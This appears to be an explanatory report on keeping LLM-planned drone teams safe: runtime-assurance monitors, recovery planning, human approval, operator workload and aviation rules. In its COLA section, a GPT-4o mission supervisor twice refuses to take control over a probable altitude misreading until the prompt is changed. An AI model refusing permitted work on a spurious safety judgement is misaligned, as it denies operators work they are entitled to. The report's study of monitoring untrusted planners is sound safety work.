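A radio dropout can leave drones following different versions of a plan. If drone one receives the new plan and drone two does not, drone one's new route could cross drone two's old one, even if each version is free of conflicts. One remedy is to have every affected drone confirm that it has received the new plan before any of them starts to follow it.

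### Handing the tasks to an allocator

If the model keeps failing to assign the tasks, conventional software can assign them. The best evidence that this works for a drone team is the simulated search by Giacomossi and colleagues, in which eight drones bid for sectors. When some drones failed, reassigning their sectors took little time compared with the whole mission.

The auction needs a correct task list, though. Each entry must give the task's location, the sensor it requires and whether a drone has already finished it. A system should therefore save the interpreted request as soon as it passes the checks, separately from any assignment. If the model never produced a valid list, the allocator has no tasks to assign. Any mistake in the list, such as the wrong camera for sector 2, carries over into the new assignment.

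The allocator may also find that the remaining drones cannot do all the work. In the working plan from the earlier three-drone example, B surveys sector 1, A surveys sector 2 and C surveys sector 3. Suppose C fails at take-off. Only B has enough battery for sector 1, so A must cover sectors 2 and 3. A would need 150 seconds to reach sector 2, 400 to survey it, 300 to survey sector 3 and 100 to fly home. That totals 950 seconds, not counting the flight between the sectors, but A has only 900.

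The two drones can cover any two of the three sectors, so one sector must wait. The allocator cannot choose which one unless somebody has ranked the sectors. The operator could do that before take-off, when there is still time to think.

### Several failsafes at once

A failsafe works without a planner or a task list, and usually without a radio link. The drone may hover, which gives the rest of the system time to respond but drains the battery. Returning to launch normally saves the aircraft but abandons its task. Landing immediately gets the drone down fastest, but it may land on a road or in a river.

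Each drone carries out these actions separately, but a single fault can trigger them across the whole team. If the ground station fails, every drone may turn for home in the same second. Two drones that are equally far from the launch point and fly at the same speed and height will then reach it together. Software that keeps drones apart may prevent a collision, but it can also leave them hovering around the landing pad and blocking each other.

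Drones also use up their reserve while waiting to land. Suppose the pad holds one drone and each landing takes 40 seconds, including the time to clear the pad. If three drones arrive together, the last one waits 80 seconds. If ten arrive together, the last one waits 360 seconds, three times a two-minute reserve.

Giving each drone its own return height and landing spot avoids most of this. Designers have to set these before take-off, because drones that have lost their link may be unable to coordinate their return order in the air.

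### How long can the planner keep control?

A fallback is useful only if it starts in time, and the Simplex architecture is the standard way to arrange this. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it to test complex new controllers safely and to update control software while a system runs.

Simplex combines an advanced controller, which performs well but has no guarantee of safety, with a simpler safe controller and a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge. This is a form of runtime assurance, which means monitoring an untrusted component and switching to a trusted one before the system breaks a safety limit. For a drone team, the language model is the advanced controller, and the safe controller can be an allocator or a return-to-launch routine.

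The monitor must not wait until the drone is in trouble. The planner may keep control only while the fallback would still succeed after the longest delay before the switch. If the fallback is to fly home, the condition is

E ≥ W + H + R

where E is the flight time left in the battery, W is the longest wait, H is the time needed to get home from wherever the drone will be after the wait, and R is the reserve.

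Suppose a drone is 240 seconds from home and must keep 120 seconds of flight time in reserve. The system gives the model three 20-second attempts at a plan while the drone hovers. If hovering and cruising use the same power, the drone needs at least 60 + 240 + 120 = 420 seconds of flight time to allow all three attempts. With 400 seconds it has time for only two, and with 360 it must head home immediately.

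What the drone does during the wait changes the answer:

| During the 60-second wait, the drone | Time home afterwards | Flight time needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Hovers | 240 s | 420 s |
| Flies directly away from home | 300 s | 480 s |
| Flies towards home | 180 s | 360 s |

Flying towards home while waiting for a plan needs no more battery than leaving immediately. But the drone may have to turn back if a good plan arrives, so this makes most sense when the battery is already close to the limit.

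Wind affects the flight time a drone needs more than the number of attempts does. A drone that flies at 10 metres per second and is 2,400 metres from home can return in 240 seconds in still air. A headwind of 5 metres per second doubles that to 480 seconds, which raises the flight time the drone must have left when it begins its three attempts from 420 seconds to 660. If it began them with only 420 seconds left, it would come down 600 metres short of home, even after using its whole reserve.

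Waiting for a plan makes it impossible to finish the mission long before it makes the trip home unsafe. In the three-drone example, B's two spare minutes allow six attempts of 20 seconds. If B waits any longer, part of the survey will be left undone, even while B can still get home safely. A good monitor would track both limits.

#### Checking the mission as well as the vehicle

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this kind of monitor on simulated cars. They gave the cars faulty commands that skipped a checkpoint, entered a restricted area or used too much of the mission's budget. An ordinary Simplex monitor, which checked only driving safety, detected none of these faults.

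| Monitor | Missions completed | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% |
| Driving safety and mission rules, looking ahead | 73% | 59% |

The third row is the most useful for drone designers. Its monitor detected many faults but did not increase the number of completed missions, because it often intervened too late to save the mission. A drone monitor that waits for the battery to reach the reserve would have the same weakness.

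Each figure comes from 108 simulated runs with a rule-based planner, and the injected faults were the kinds that the best monitor looks for. A language model could make other kinds of mistakes, so 73% is not a forecast for drones. The look-ahead check took 0.08 milliseconds per step, which suggests that computing time is no reason to leave it out.

#### Returning control to the planner

A monitor can also hand control back once the system is safe and stable, as in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025). If a new plan arrives ten seconds after a drone has turned for home, the checks have to run again from its current position and battery level. It also makes sense to require some spare flight time before handing back control, or the drone could alternate between going home and resuming its task.

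The original design requires proof in advance that the safe controller is safe, which is difficult for model predictive control. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this proof. In one case study, model predictive control coordinated several robots safely even though the controllers sometimes produced unsafe commands. This makes the approach attractive for drone teams, whose best motion controllers often use model predictive control.

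*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones that use language models. Its monitor switches at thresholds set by testing. The 20 seconds in the example should likewise be based on measured reply times, preferably over the network the drones will use.

### Keeping escape routes open

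Sometimes there is a better response than flying home, but a language model may need several seconds to find it. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for this situation, AESOP, which plans several escape routes and keeps them all usable until the model has chosen one.

AESOP first checks whether the scene is unusual. A small, fast language model converts a description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the description's meaning. Software compares this embedding with those from earlier normal flights. If none are similar, it raises an alarm and sends the scene to a larger, slower model. That model decides whether the drone should continue or go to one of several recovery areas, such as an empty field.

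Meanwhile, a model predictive controller plans a route to each recovery area. All the routes must begin with the same commands. For two routes this means

u¹(k) = u²(k) for every step k up to K

where u is the command to the drone and K is the longest time the slow model may take, counted in control steps. The drone can fly these shared steps without knowing which route it will need. It usually slows down, because a fast drone would soon pass the point where it could still turn towards one of the areas.

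Sinha and colleagues proved that the drone stays within its limits and that at least one recovery area is always within reach. Once the slow model picks an area, the drone reaches it within a fixed time of the alarm. The proof assumes an accurate model of the drone's motion, a safe starting position and an answer from the slow model within K steps.

#### Results on a quadrotor

In simulation, a quadrotor delivering a package could divert to a car park or a field. The controller planned 4 seconds ahead and allowed 1.5 seconds for the model's answer. In all 500 scenarios, the drone reached the recovery area the model had chosen. A planner that prepared a fallback but did not allow for the model's delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that began planning only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%.

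The 100% figure is how often the drone reached the chosen area, whether or not the choice was right. In separate written scenarios about an air taxi, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and in 10% of the harmless ones. Newer models would probably do better.

Sinha and colleagues also flew one real quadrotor that had to land on a red box. The quadrotor diverted to a blue box when another drone was already on the red one, and went to a holding zone and hovered when both were occupied. An unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm too, but the slow model correctly let the landing go ahead.

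The hardware measurements show why the choice of K matters. GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average to reason through a scene and answer, while GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.9 seconds. If GPT-4's times followed a normal distribution, nearly four in ten of its replies would miss a 20-second limit. Sinha and colleagues leave the response to a missed limit for future work. The simplest response would be to send the drone to a default recovery area when the timer runs out.

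#### Preparing the answer before the emergency

AESOP needed people to define recovery areas in advance. FORTRESS, a system presented by Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, automates part of this work. During normal flight, a vision-language model looks for places that match a general description, such as "empty flat roofs", and the software stores their coordinates. Another model lists dangers to avoid, such as high temperatures or people nearby.

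On a real quadrotor, finding possible landing points took 5.8 seconds and listing dangers took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. Both steps can be done before an emergency. Once the alarm sounds, the software needs about 0.01 seconds to judge whether a place is dangerous and 1.3 seconds to plan a route. If it finds no safe route to one landing point, it tries the next.

In simulated flights over a city, FORTRESS produced successful and safe plans more often than a planner based on AESOP, which did not avoid dangerous areas on the way to its landing site. FORTRESS models each danger as a fixed circle, which suits stationary dangers, such as a burning roof, better than moving ones, such as a crowd.

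Both systems protect a single drone. If three drones in a team had stored the same empty roof as their emergency landing site, they would all head for it after a failure that affected all three. A team version would have to reserve a separate landing site for each drone and update the reservations as the drones move.

### A language model that supervises a conventional controller

Losing the planner does less damage if the drones can stay coordinated without it. *UAVGENT* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) puts a language model in a supervising role above conventional multi-agent control. For example, the operator might ask the drones to follow three cars in a grid. At regular intervals, the model compares the drones' positions with that instruction and sends corrected target positions only if they don't match.

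Between these checks, each drone steers by its neighbours. Its velocity command is

uᵢ = Σⱼ [(pⱼ − pᵢ) − (rⱼ − rᵢ)]

where p is an actual position, r is a target position and the sum covers every drone or car within sensing range. If a neighbour is 12 metres to the east and should be 10 metres to the east, the drone moves east. No language model takes part in this step, so a late reply leaves the drones holding the last formation they received.

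#### The error bound

Zhang, Deng and colleagues proved a limit on the formation error, which combines the differences between the wanted and actual relative positions. If the error is e₀ just after a check, then t seconds later it is at most

e₀ · exp(−λt) + (w/λ)(1 − exp(−λt))

Here w is the largest effect of disturbances such as wind. The number λ depends on which drones can sense each other, and errors shrink faster when λ is larger.

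Suppose λ is 0.5 per second, w is 0.5 metres per second and the formation starts with an error of 10 metres. After ten seconds the bound is about 1.1 metres. It then settles at 1 metre however long the model sends no plan, which is useful in a fallback.

But the bound covers only how closely the drones follow the model's targets, and any error in the targets adds to it. If the model's target shape is off by 50 metres, the controller will still follow it accurately, but the limit in the example rises to about 51 metres.

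A second result covers long missions in which the model is sometimes wrong. If its targets are 50 metres off when it is wrong, at one check in ten, and 1 metre off when it is right, they add 5.9 metres to the bound on the average error. The average does not show the periods when the drones are 50 metres out.

Frequent corrections can also make the bound worse. Each new set of targets may shift the formation by a distance J, which adds J/(λΔt) to the long-run bound, where Δt is the time between checks. With shifts of up to 5 metres, this adds 1 metre if checks are ten seconds apart and 5 metres if they are two seconds apart. Keeping the same targets is therefore better when the formation is roughly right, and the prompt includes an instruction to ignore small deviations.

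#### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that between checks each drone keeps the same neighbours, that the target relative positions stay constant and that the group is connected. The formation must also be able to follow the cars' movement. The proof further assumes that drones respond directly to velocity commands, apart from a limited disturbance, and its equations leave out battery charge. The algorithm can still run when some of these conditions fail, but the guarantee no longer applies.

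In one simulation, three cars with 24 drones above them split up at a junction. The conventional layer quickly sent each drone after a nearby car, which left uneven groups and distorted grids. At later checks, the language model evened out the groups and restored the grids without help from the operator. Without the model, the drones would have kept following the cars in an untidy formation, which is probably acceptable.

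The search missions depend more on the model, because the supervisor gives a drone its next waypoint after the drone has searched the last one and found nothing. If no reply comes, the drone has nowhere new to go, so adding a stored list of spare waypoints would be sensible.

The bound also doesn't ensure that the drones stay apart. The default spacing in the prompts is 2 metres, so an error of 2 metres between two neighbours could put them in the same place. A separate safety filter would still have to prevent collisions.

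### Fixed failsafes or the model's own choice?

Some systems let the language model choose the emergency action. In *REAL*, Tagliabue, Kondo and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-4 to a real multirotor and let it select from a list of functions, which included adding thrust, changing controller settings and making an emergency landing. The model responded every one to ten seconds.

In one flight, the researchers pulled on a cable attached to the drone to make it swing. Onboard software measured the swinging and logged a message about "DANGEROUS oscillations". GPT-4 ordered a landing after reading the message, even though the prompt had not mentioned oscillations.

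This shows that a model can react sensibly to a fault its designers did not list, but conventional software had already detected the fault and labelled it dangerous. A rule that lands the drone when the swinging passes a threshold would have done the same sooner. With one decision every ten seconds, a drone drifting at 2 metres per second could move 20 metres before the model responded.

The wording of the prompt also changed the drone's behaviour. GPT-4 was less likely to land the drone without the sentences that encouraged emergency landings, and more likely to land it immediately when the prompt used "MUST" in capitals. Tagliabue and colleagues see this as a possible way to specify how much risk a mission may take. But this sensitivity is worrying in an emergency system, because a small edit to the prompt could change when a drone aborts its mission, and new tests would be needed to measure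 by how much.

In Agent4Drone, the agent makes a similar choice itself and gives priority to hovering, returning or landing when it is very uncertain. This is a reasonable first response, but a model that is wrong and confident would not use it.

A fixed failsafe is easier to test because it always responds to a given reading the same way. But it ignores anything its designers left out, so it may land a drone on a burning roof. It is probably better to let the model choose between recovery actions that software has already checked, as in AESOP, and to let a fixed rule decide when time is up.

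### Training a fast policy before flight

Another option is to use the language model only before the mission. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into Lightweight Neural Policies for Multi-Agent UAV Coordination*, Pokharel and Bulut had Gemini 2.5 Flash direct simulated drones, then trained a small neural network to imitate its decisions. The network takes 26 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary processor and occupies about 20 megabytes, so it could plausibly run on a drone without a connection.

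The drones had to cover at least 99% of a grid while avoiding obstacles and each other. Pokharel and Bulut first asked the model for complete routes, but many were random or impossible to fly. They then asked it to score each possible next move from 0 to 100, and each drone took the highest-scoring move. Twenty missions produced enough scored moves to train and test the network.

The network was also tested on team sizes left out of its training data. Over seven such missions, it needed 205 time steps in total, compared with 190 for the language model, and it finished sooner in two of them. The extra time steps are a small loss, given that the network decides much faster.

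In another test, one drone failed at step 15 and the team lost credit for the area it had covered. The remaining drones reached the coverage target at step 47 without a new plan from a language model. This is encouraging, but it is a single example on a flat grid that didn't model batteries.

In one of five configurations tested for consistency, some of the network's runs stalled at 97.9% and 98.7% coverage until they reached the 80-step limit. On a 900-cell grid, 98.7% coverage would leave about 12 cells unsearched. A simple routine that sends the nearest drone to each remaining cell would probably fix this.

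Such a policy can replace a slow model only for the kind of mission it was trained on. It cannot read new instructions, and it may copy its teacher's mistakes. Pokharel and Bulut compared it with the language model but not with a conventional coverage planner, which would also be fast and need no training. *PEACE* proposes, as future work, training a compact model on its mission logs so that the drone can react to moving targets and new obstacles.

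### Comparing the fallbacks

Most of these experiments examine one fallback at a time. AESOP compared recovery planners on a single drone. Giacomossi and colleagues tested an auction with a team, but no language model had failed beforehand. Tsai and Hariri compared monitors on cars. These results therefore cannot show how many more missions a drone team would save by retrying before it turns to an allocator, or how often the retries would use up time the allocator needed.

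A useful test would run one drone team through the same missions and faults several times, changing only the fallback. The faults should include a late reply, a rejected plan and a lost drone. Researchers could count completed tasks and close approaches, and measure the battery charge left at landing. At least one fault should affect every drone at once, because a return-to-launch that works for one aircraft can still leave ten waiting for the same pad.

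## When must a human decide, and what do aviation rules require?

A human operator can also be the fallback when software cannot determine whether a plan is good. Designers involve the operator in three ways. The operator may approve every plan before the drones act on it, as in the Danish prototype by Merritt and colleagues. The system may refer only those decisions that are uncertain or have serious consequences to the operator. Or the drones may act on their own while the operator watches and can step in.

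The operator's role matters most when the operator doesn't answer. If every plan needs approval, an operator who is busy with another drone delays the mission, but the drones won't carry out a bad plan while they wait. If the operator only supervises, they will carry it out unless the operator steps in. Asking the operator about some decisions is a compromise, and it works only if the software can identify the ones that need a person.

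### Asking only about uncertain decisions

*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for drones searching for a missing person. In its system, CAIRN, a language model takes over when a drone finds a possible clue, such as a hat or a backpack, and assesses whether the clue is relevant, what it implies and where to search next.

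Models can be inconsistent when judging whether a find is relevant. In one example, the picture showed a damaged blue bicycle, but the missing cyclist had been riding a red one. The model called the blue bicycle relevant in one reply and irrelevant in another.

CAIRN therefore keeps a separate estimate of which of five strategies is most likely to find the person: searching the surrounding region, trails, waterways, shelters or terrain contours. The first estimate depends on the terrain, the weather and the kind of person, because a small child tends to stay close by while a healthy adult often follows a trail. When a clue supports strategy i, its probability p rises to

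p_new = (1 + γ)p / (1 + γp)

and the other probabilities shrink so that the total stays at 1. The number γ combines the clue's relevance, the confidence that the object is what it seems to be, and the confidence in what it implies. A clue that scores high on all three gets γ = 0.8.

For example, the region search might start at 65% and the waterways search at 12%. With γ = 0.8, a red hat floating in a lake would raise the waterways search to about 20% and lower the region search to 59%. The waterways search would overtake the region search after three such clues.

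CAIRN then uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, to decide how much freedom the drones have. On a scale from 0 (certainty) to 1 (all five equally likely), the entropy is

H = −(Σ p log p) / log 5

When the region search has 65% and no other strategy has more than 12%, H is about 0.69, which CAIRN treats as low. A drone may then continue the region search or switch to it, but needs the operator's approval to switch away from it. If four strategies have 21% to 23% each and the contour search has 12%, H is about 0.99. A drone may then switch among those four if it notifies the operator, but needs approval for a contour search.

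CAIRN requests approval mainly when a drone's planned action goes against a confident estimate. When the estimate is nearly flat, the drones have more freedom to act without approval. That makes sense if the options are about equally good and a wrong choice is easy to reverse. It is riskier if the estimate is flat because the system's assessment of the situation is wrong, since a person could then help most.

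The operator may also have to approve a task if it would use too many resources for its expected value. Such tasks wait in a queue until a person or the central planner approves them, whereas a drone can make a two-minute detour to inspect a red object in a tree without approval. Three more language-model agents check for safety, ethical and regulatory problems. If their assessments conflict, for example over crossing protected airspace to investigate a capsized boat, the operator decides. Geofences and battery reserves apply regardless of the agents' assessments.

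Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested CAIRN in simulation with GPT-4o, using seven profiles of lost people, 20 clues and three locations. In the published example, seven drones searched for a girl near a lake. After they found a doll and later a red hat by the shore, the operator confirmed a switch to searching the water, and a drone found her on the lakeshore. The system behaved as the researchers expected, but they had placed the clues and set many of the probabilities by their own judgement. They reported no error rates and did not measure how well operators handled the questions.

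The process was also slow, with each language-model stage taking 30 to 45 seconds. Only the last of the five stages determines whether to involve a person, and running all five in a row would take 150 to 225 seconds. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would cover 1.5 to 2.25 kilometres in that time.

### Checking the search plan against a map

Two of the three numbers behind γ come from the language model, so a confident mistake by the model moves CAIRN's estimate in the wrong direction. A later system from the same group, described in *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2025), adds a more independent check. It calculates how likely the missing person is to be in each part of the map. To do this, it multiplies how easily the person could have reached a place by how strongly its features, such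 as trails or shorelines, tend to attract lost people.

The software then compares the search area the language model proposed with the alternatives. It accepts the plan if the area's rank and its score relative to the best area are both high enough. If not, but either one passes a lower threshold, the software sends the plan to the operator. Otherwise, it rejects the plan. The thresholds loosen as entropy rises, so the operator receives some plans that the software would have rejected at lower entropy.

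The researchers built 350 test cases from ten search missions. Before the map took account of the new clue, the results were:

| Position of the clue | Accepted | Sent to a person | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely search area | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Far from the last known position | 26% | 30% | 44% |

The software accepted more plans in both groups after it updated the map with the clue. The update could let the drones act with less help, but it makes the check less independent because the language model decides which clues are relevant enough to change the map. A mistaken clue would make a search around it look more reasonable. In these tests, the model rejected all ten irrelevant clues and missed three of the 50 relevant ones. The percentages in the table measure how often the check intervened, not its accuracy.

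The language model took about 12 seconds per clue. The map check took about 3 seconds for a region of one square kilometre and a minute for a region of 66 square kilometres, which was mostly short enough for a drone to continue its current task while it waited.

### Supervising three real drones

Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan, in *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution*, tested a system in which the operator mainly supervises. Their system, COLA, used GPT-4o and divided the work as follows:

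| Component or person | Work |
|---|---|
| Mission supervisor (language model) | Divides the waypoints among the drones and reassigns them |
| Agent for each drone (language model) | Checks whether orders are feasible, monitors the battery and starts the return |
| ArduPilot autopilot | Flies the drone |
| Operator | Watches a map and gives orders by chat |
| Safety pilot for each drone | Launches it, hands over control in the air and can take it back |

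In simulation, the agents also generated search patterns and reassigned waypoints when a drone's battery ran low. Ludwig and colleagues then made four live flights with three drones while an outside team observed. A flight succeeded if the agents took control on command, divided the mission correctly, flew the waypoints and returned every drone without a pilot's help.

In the first flight, one drone missed its final waypoint in the wind, so its return never started and it needed a manual override. Ludwig and colleagues count this flight as a success with one exception, but by their own definition only the fourth flight fully succeeded. In the second and third, the mission supervisor refused to take control because it determined that the safety conditions were not met. A discrepancy in the reported altitude probably caused this. The refusals did no harm because a pilot was already flying each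 drone.

The fourth flight worked after the team changed the safety instructions in the prompt. During the flight, the operator made an unplanned request for one drone to return early and another to take over its waypoints, and the agents did both. None of the hardware tests described earlier included such a reassignment. The flight was still a limited test of replanning, because the operator had already decided which drone should leave.

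Changing the prompt to end the refusals is a little worrying, because one good flight does not show that the model will still refuse when it should with the new prompt. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that such systems need fixed safety logic. For example, a simple timer could have started the missed return in the first flight.

The operator also behaved differently under pressure than in simulation. When the mission supervisor refused control, the operator kept repeating the command. Ludwig and colleagues see this as a reason to provide clearer confirmations and a separate way to control the drones when the agents do not respond as expected.

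### Is human approval a good fallback?

Operators, like models, take time to answer, and several drones may need an answer at once. In the working plan for the three drones, B has two spare minutes. If the operator takes one minute per decision and B is third in the queue, B waits three minutes and can no longer finish sector 1 within its usable battery time. A drone can avoid this problem by continuing its current task while it waits, as in the system by Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues, unless the operator is deciding whether that task should continue.

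If N drones each need a decision every T seconds, and each decision takes S seconds, the operator is busy for a fraction NS/T of the time. With one decision per drone every ten minutes and one minute per decision, ten drones would take up all of the operator's time. If only 43% of plans went to the operator, as in the likely search areas above, the limit would be about 23 drones. Long queues would form with fewer drones than that, because plans needing a decision arrive at irregular intervals.

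Oregon State University and the delivery company Wing have studied how fleet size affects pilots of conventional delivery drones. The m:N Working Group's *Meeting Summary* (2025) reports that, in the first results, pilots' workload and awareness of the situation showed no major change as the number of nests, the sites from which the drones operate, varied from 10 to 24. But when pilots had to deal with two possible conflicts with other aircraft at once, their measured workload was at its lowest while their awareness fell, so a low workload does not prove that an operator has noticed everything.

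These results may not carry over to a team with a language-model planner, because delivery flights are fairly routine and the pilots did not have to judge whether a search plan made sense. Julie Adams, who presented the study, said communication requirements affected workload and performance more than the number of drones did. If that also holds for search teams, designers should limit how often the drones request human input, as well as the number of drones.

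NASA's Langley Research Center plans to hand a drone with a problem to a second operator who can concentrate on it. In *Human-LLM Synergy in Context-Aware Adaptive Architecture for Scalable Drone Swarm Operation*, Sadik, Ashfaq and colleagues (2025) use a language model to choose how a swarm organises itself and to keep the operator informed. They expect this to reduce the operator's workload, but their simulations measured energy use, connectivity and swarm size, not workload.

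Even an operator with plenty of time may approve a bad plan. In the two studies of movement rules described earlier, people often misjudged whether the rules would work. A model can also give a persuasive reason for a wrong answer, as when it wrongly called the blue bicycle relevant and explained that the damage suggested an accident. An operator who read only this explanation might agree, but would probably notice the colour if they compared the picture with the description.

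CAIRN's interface shows the operator the picture, the location, the plan, the reasons for it and its cost, which seems sensible. But none of these drone studies measured how often operators catch a plausible mistake. A good test would mix known bad plans with good ones and count how many bad ones the operator approves as the questions become more frequent. Until that is tested, it makes sense to ask people about intentions and priorities, such as which sector to give up, and to leave battery calculations to software.

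### The rules in December 2026

Aviation rules add another limit, because they determine who is responsible for each drone. The main texts differ in legal force:

| Text | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| US Part 107 | Law | Flights by drones under 55 pounds |
| US Part 108 | Proposal | Routine flights beyond visual line of sight |
| SORA | Guidance | Risk assessment for drone operations in Europe |
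| EASA's concept papers on AI | Guidance | Evidence for AI used in aviation |
| ASTM F3269 | Voluntary standard | Runtime assurance |

#### One pilot for each drone

Under current US rules, one person may not act as pilot in command of more than one drone at a time. eCFR's *Part 107* (2016), in its June 2026 version, also requires the pilot or a visual observer to be able to see the drone throughout the flight. An operator who only types requests would still be pilot in command of all three drones in the earlier example, so the mission would need three pilots or a waiver. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, can waive the one-drone limit for swarms, according to Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*.

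The pilot has final authority over the flight and must be able to direct the drone so that it follows the rules. Before take-off, the pilot must assess the weather, the airspace and the people below, and make sure there is enough power for the planned flight. A language model can help with this work, but the pilot remains responsible for it. The operating rules do not require the pilot to approve each plan, so supervision can be enough, provided that the pilot can intervene in practice.

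#### A supervisor for the whole operation

Operators who fly drones beyond visual line of sight have relied on case-by-case permissions, which *Long-Awaited Proposed BVLOS Drone Rule Published* (NBAA, 2025), from a US business aviation association, calls "a web of waivers and exemptions". The FAA's proposed Part 108, published in August 2025, would replace much of this with standard rules. The final version has been under government review since 10 July 2026, and *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) gives 7 December as the legal deadline for issuing it. As of 3 December, Part 108 was still a proposal, so operators could not yet fly under it.

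The proposal would shift final authority over all of an operator's drones to an operations supervisor, as Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* describes. Flight coordinators would oversee the flights directly. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* says operators would appoint coordinators as needed, whereas Holland & Knight (2025) describes a supervisor and a coordinator for each operation. Both law firms say neither role would need an FAA pilot certificate.

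This suits a language-model planner better than Part 107 does, because automation would do most of the flying under the proposal. DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025) quotes a passage describing how the industry increasingly relies on technology instead of human intervention for safe flight. That does not mean language models are approved, and a supervisor would still be responsible for the results.

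Sharing airspace with crewed aircraft remains a difficult issue. Under the proposal, some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. The FAA reopened public comments on this part in January 2026, and Ryan reports that US government auditors later found gaps in the agency's planning for communications and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

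#### Europe and voluntary standards

In Europe, an operator planning a flight that is more than low-risk usually needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The law requires the assessment, and the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is the usual accepted method. SORA considers the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft. Higher-risk flights need stronger safeguards and better evidence that those safeguards work.

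The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has also published concept papers and roadmaps on AI. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) groups these with similar work by the FAA and a joint industry standard still in development. According to the paper, all of them set hard limits on a learned component, place it behind an independent monitor and keep a person involved, but they do not form a single certification system.

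ASTM F3269 is a voluntary standard for runtime assurance, the approach behind the Simplex architecture described earlier. Following it does not give an operator permission to fly.

### Is a trusted checker enough?

Most small drones in the US do not currently need a certified planner. Part 107 exempts these drones from the FAA's certification procedures for aircraft and parts, except for one category of flight over people, and relies on the pilot instead. Part 108 would require manufacturers to show that their drones meet industry standards, so what those standards require of a planner would matter more.

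One view is that an uncertified planner is acceptable if it can act only through a trusted checker and fallback. Grosvenor and colleagues are developing such an automation system, in which learned models propose actions, fixed rules block unsafe ones and validated physical calculations determine the decision. They argue that language models should not automate important safety decisions, though these models can help people express what they want and review evidence. A model's confidence is not a sufficient check, because the model may be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

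A big practical advantage of this approach is that a geofence or battery check can stay the same when the language model changes. This matters because language models change often and are hard to test completely.

The opposing view is that the planner affects safety in ways the checker does not cover. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues point out that a plan can be physically safe and still be wrong for the mission. They note that limits on physical behaviour have established standards, but checking the quality of a model's decisions has no comparable guidance. The driving-safety monitor on the simulated cars described earlier had the same limitation.

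Part of the disagreement is about whose safety counts. Part 107 mainly addresses danger to people on the ground, other aircraft and property. If drone C searches sector 2 without a thermal camera and lands normally, it endangers none of these, but a missing person in that sector may die. So an aviation regulator could reasonably accept the flight while a rescue service rejects the planner.

The planner can also make ordinary flights less safe by triggering the fallback too often. Suppose one forced landing in 10,000 injures somebody. A planner that causes a forced landing every 100 missions would then lead to one injury per million missions, while a planner that causes one every five missions would lead to one injury per 50,000, with the same checker and fallback. Regulators would therefore need some evidence about the planner even if they trusted the checker completely.

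A checker and fallback can probably make an uncertified planner acceptable for a crop survey, if tests show that forced landings are rare. For a search and rescue mission, the operator also needs evidence that the planner, checks and people together find the search target. This means repeating the tests when the model or its prompt changes, but it doesn't require certifying the language model by itself.
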